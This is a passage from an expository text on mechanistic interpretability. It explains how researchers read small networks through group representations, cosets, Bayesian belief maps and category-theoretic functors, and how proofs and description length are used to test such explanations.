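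Another view is that no single model is a mechanistic explanation. Scientists always use a model together with background knowledge and other models, some of which may contradict it, and the whole set together provides the explanation. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, attributes part of the disagreement to confusing questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and mechanistic explanation.

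This view fits the indirect object identification circuit well. The diagram shows which heads interact, the algorithm shows what they do together, and the measurements of attention show what the labels mean. A reader also has to know how a transformer works, and could not explain why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" from the diagram alone.

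## Viewing a network through another structure

Group representations in mathematics are similar to representation-as, but stricter. Mathematicians use them to study one object through another that they understand better, and the translation between the two must preserve an operation such as addition. Some researchers have interpreted neural networks in this way, translating activations into rotations, matrices or beliefs.

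### Numbers as rotations

A group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One element must leave everything unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, in which we divide each sum by 5 and keep the remainder, so 2 + 4 = 1.

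We can represent each number n as a rotation by 72n degrees. The number 2 becomes 144° and 4 becomes 288°. Together they make 432°, a full turn plus 72°, and 72° is the rotation for 1. In general,

```
ρ(a + b) = ρ(a) · ρ(b)
```

where ρ(n) is the rotation for n, and the dot means carrying out one rotation after the other. Most translations fail this condition. If n became a rotation by 70n degrees, 2 and 4 would together make 60°, but the rotation for 1 would be 70°. Several translations do pass, including 144n degrees. Another sends every number to no rotation at all, which preserves addition but tells us nothing about the numbers.

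Rotations have angles and cosines, which the numbers 0 to 4 lack, and we can use them to add. To find 2 + 4, we rotate by the angles for 2 and 4, rotate back by the angle for a candidate answer c, and take the cosine of the remaining angle. The cosine is 1 only if the rotations cancel.

| Candidate c | Cosine, 72° per step | Cosine, 144° per step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
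| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either column of cosines is enough to find the answer, but adding them increases its lead over the next candidate from 0.69 to 2.5.

### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

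The network first turns the numbers a and b into cosines and sines at several frequencies w, each a multiple of 360/113 degrees. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

The last step scores each candidate c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies w. The network uses only five frequencies (the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

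A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, but removing all the others did not. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas increased the network's loss, a measure of error, by only 3%.

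When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the five cosines, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. This suggests that the remaining 5% of the variance doesn't help with addition. But the network does produce that variance, so the formula is a slightly inaccurate model of the network even though it is slightly better at addition.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) builds on this account by studying how training produces the rotations in simpler two-layer networks, and how those networks use them. However, not every network that adds has the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different circuits after changing the training settings.

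### Shuffles as matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same method for every finite group. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, points out that the test consists of new combinations of shuffles the network saw in training, so a network can succeed only by learning the rule.

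Matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can represent all the shuffles faithfully. Rotations of the plane cannot, because the order of two rotations never affects the result, while the order of two shuffles can. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their combination. In the sign representation, each matrix is a single number, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd one. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices.

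In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network

1. looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined shuffle;
3. scores each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix of the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries of the result.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the third step, the trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then multiply to the identity. For a rotation of the plane by an angle θ, the trace is 2·cos θ, so the method for modular addition is a special case.

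In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Of its 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and 2 were never active. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing the matrices for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

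Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used the method, though networks with different random seeds often used different representations. Across 50 seeds, the networks for five cards usually learned the standard representation. They learned another representation with matrices of the same size much less often, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

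### The same networks, read through cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for five and six cards but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In their account, the neurons track where individual cards go.

Suppose a neuron checks whether two shuffles, applied in sequence, move the card in position 1 to position 5. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It takes the value of the position to which the first shuffle moves the card, and subtracts the value of the position from which the second shuffle moves a card to position 5. The result is zero exactly when these two positions are the same, in which case the card from position 1 ends up in position 5.

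The neuron's ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect those. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

The 24 shuffles that move the first card to a given position form a coset. Cosets come from subgroups, smaller groups inside the whole group, such as the shuffles that leave the first card in place. Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the five-card group. Across their networks for five and six cards, more than 99.2% of neurons at least partly followed the cosets of a subgroup, and most of these did so almost perfectly.

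They also tested the account by intervening on 128 networks for five cards. Reversing the sign of the neurons' input from one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of 0, so that one neuron could do what otherwise took two. The loss fell, as they expected, and they point out that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this.

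A network's scores are poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts. In the standard representation, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. The trace in Chughtai and colleagues' third step is therefore the number of cards that the combined shuffle and the candidate put in the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching positions gives the same scores, apart from a constant, without multiplying any matrices.

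### Combining the two readings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The structure is easiest to picture for four cards, each represented by a corner of a regular tetrahedron. Every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. These rotations and reflections are the matrices of the standard representation. Five cards are represented by five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

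A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, and each neuron uses the matrices only through their effect on its own pair. Shuffles that move a given point to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one shuffle has this form exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams found.

They could also explain why the networks learn some representations more often than others. The standard representation has five points, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The rarer representation with matrices of the same size needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

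### Short proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by how much each one helps to prove about a network. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the network's exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should provide a shortcut, so they wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which must hold even if the explanation is false.

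A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer leads in it. It then uses the real network's weights to put an upper bound on how much of this lead the real network could lose. For example, if the right answer leads by 10 points and the real network can lose at most 6 of them, the real network must also give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. Wu and colleagues say that symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair, so the program has to run the idealised network only once.

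They tested 100 networks for five cards. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks' average accuracy was 100%. The program based on Wu and colleagues' account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. In many of these failures, they found that the network departed from the account, for instance because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. For the 55 networks without a known departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

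The program based on cosets never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues do not consider this a refutation, because its assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. The coset account also leaves many weights unspecified. For example, it requires certain sums to be zero but doesn't specify how far from zero the others should be. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account, since it doesn't explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

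They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account.

It is hard to get a short proof from a contrived map. A table with a separate entry for every input saves no time, because the program has to check every entry. But a proof guarantees only that the network is accurate, and two different explanations might both lead to short proofs. The method also needs a definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for shuffles but not for most uses of a language model.

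### Machine states as beliefs

Someone can also view a machine as a reasoner and translate its internal states into beliefs about the world. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define when such an interpretation is consistent. The machine has a state y, and each input s changes the state, possibly at random. An interpretation adds two things:

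- a map ψ that turns each state y into a belief, written ψ(h | y), which is the probability of each hidden state h of the world;
- a model κ of how the world works, where κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that the hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the input s.

For a machine with finitely many states, the interpretation is consistent if this equation holds whenever an input s that the model considers possible can change the state from y to y′:

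```
ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y)

where  P(h′, s | y) = sum over h of  ψ(h | y) · κ(h′, s | h)
and    P(s | y)     = sum over h′ of P(h′, s | y)
```

The right side of the first equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. So translating the machine's new state must give the same belief as translating its old state and then applying Bayes' rule.

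Virgo and colleagues give the example of a counter that records how many more heads than tails it has received. Suppose we interpret its count as a belief about which of two coins is being flipped, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads a third of the time. A count of 0 means the two coins are equally likely. Each head doubles the odds of the first coin and each tail halves them, so the probability of the first coin is 2/3 at a count of 1 and 4/5 at a count of 2. The interpretation is consistent because Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities.

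But the same counter is consistent with two other coins, one that lands heads three-quarters of the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. Each head then triples the odds, and the probability at a count of 1 is 3/4. Nobody can tell from examining the counter which interpretation is right. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could decide.

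The beliefs can also be wrong about the world. If someone feeds the counter heads and tails in strict alternation, its count moves back and forth between 0 and 1. Its beliefs remain consistent, although no coin is involved and the counter never detects the pattern.

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, in which the world has only one possible hidden state and there is nothing to learn. In a finite machine, more informative interpretations require some transitions to be impossible. If every input could lead to every state, the same state could follow both a head and a tail, but it could not stand for a different belief in each case.

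In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs inside a transformer trained to predict sequences from an artificial source with three hidden states. They knew how the source worked, so they could calculate the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after seeing a sequence. The three probabilities make up the observer's belief. Because they add up to 1, the researchers could plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

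They then looked for a linear map from the activations at the end of the residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal, although the network's task was only to predict the next symbol.

If the map gives the ideal belief after every sequence, the beliefs also change according to Bayes' rule whenever a symbol is added, so the result comes close to meeting Virgo and colleagues' condition. However, a transformer's attention heads use information from all earlier positions, not just the last one, to compute the next activations. The machine's state, in Virgo and colleagues' sense, is therefore everything the network stores about the sequence so far.

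The ambiguity of the counter matters less here, because Shai and colleagues built the source and knew the correct beliefs. But the linear map is a probe, so by itself it doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs to predict.

### From wiring to behaviour

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a framework for explaining a network through its parts. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. A network's wiring is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and its behaviour consists of the functions that the boxes compute. A functor connects the two. It assigns a function to each box in such a way that joining boxes in the diagram corresponds to composing their functions:

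```
⟦g after f⟧ = ⟦g⟧ ∘ ⟦f⟧
```

The brackets stand for "the function computed by". The XOR network has one box for each hidden unit and one for the output. For instance, the functor assigns max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) to the box for h2. Composing the functions of the three boxes gives the function of the whole network. A group representation is also a functor, since it preserves how the group's elements combine.

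An explanation then labels the boxes in terms that people understand. Gauderis and colleagues require the labels to satisfy

```
I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧
```

Here I_S is the label a box receives from its place in the diagram, and I_C is the label that fits its function. Suppose a diagram of the XOR network labels h1 "exactly one input is 1". The function of h1 is max(0, x1 + x2), which is also above zero when both inputs are 1, so the label that fits is "at least one input is 1". The two labels differ, so the condition fails.

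A vague label can still pass. "A mathematical function" is true of every box, for example. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone could use the label to reconstruct each box's function to within a tolerance ε:

```
d(⟦f⟧, function reconstructed from the label of f) ≤ ε,   for every box f
```

where d measures the difference between two functions. On the four inputs, the label "at least one input is 1" gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, while h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2. The largest error is 1. The label "number of inputs that are 1" gives h1 exactly. This requirement can be stricter than causal abstraction, which accepted OR as a perfect match for h1. But researchers can choose a d that ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and the two standards then agree about OR.

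Gauderis and colleagues argue that reconstructing every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstruction is exact, but small errors can grow, as they did for the double pendulum. If a reconstruction gives h2 as 0.7 instead of 1 on the input (1, 1), the output unit computes 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which the user reads as 1 instead of 0.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the explanation with the shortest description among those that are accurate enough. They divide the description's length into what is needed to describe the network's parts and wiring and what is needed to relate those parts to human concepts. They illustrate the first with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours, counting 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

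| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, with a shared input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, without the needless connection to the colour box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The shortest description is also the clearest, because it shows that the classifier identifies animals and colours separately. But this ranking depends partly on the number of bits assigned to each box or wire. If that number were 80, the single large box would have the shortest description, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the fully separated version. Removing the needless connection shortens the description whatever the number is, since it removes a wire and eight weights and adds nothing.

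A short description isn't necessarily easy to understand either. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression improves an explanation only if the bits it saves at least equal the extra bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how many bits it takes to relate parts to concepts. They suggest using a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts that people find readable, such as sparse ones. This works only if the researcher has judged correctly what people find readable.

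The framework of Gauderis and colleagues also clarifies a trade-off between existing methods. A transcoder that imitates a single MLP has to match that MLP, so it cannot reveal a mechanism that spans several parts of the network. Attribution graphs only have to match the network's overall behaviour, so their parts can be more natural but are harder to locate in the original network. The framework has not yet been tested on a trained network.

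### Whether this is more than a model

All three approaches can connect very different kinds of objects, such as activations and rotations, or the state of a counter and a belief. They also preserve operations, so established results about one object apply to the other. This was especially useful for the networks trained on groups. Mathematicians can list the basic representations of any finite group, so researchers knew in advance which patterns to look for in networks that nobody had examined. The same theory later helped explain why some representations were more common than others.

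But a state map that makes a diagram commute already preserves operations, and each condition in this section can be drawn as a commuting diagram. The logic gates were also at least as unlike activations as rotations and beliefs are.

These approaches also face the problem of maps that are too easy to find. The trivial representation, the world with one hidden state and the label "a mathematical function" all satisfy the basic conditions. A rich theory doesn't solve this problem either. In the case of the shuffles, two teams used the mathematics of groups to interpret the same kind of network and disagreed about what it computed. Further progress came from examining the weights more closely and applying a stricter test.

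A functor does add one requirement to those for a single network's state map, because it must also cover other ways of wiring the same parts together. Suppose we feed the output of one XOR network into a second copy, along with a third input. Applying the rule "either, but not both" twice predicts an output of 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, which is correct for all eight input combinations.

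Suppose an interchange intervention in the first copy makes it output 2. The model with two logic gates is still right about the first copy alone, because the user reads 2 as 1. But if the third input is 0, the second copy receives 2 and 0, computes h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and outputs 0, while the gates predict 1. Treating 1 and 2 as the same value therefore causes an error when another network uses the output.

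This requirement is stronger than matching one network, but it is still a requirement on a model. It matters to an engineer who wants to reuse a part elsewhere, but it isn't needed to explain only the original XOR network.
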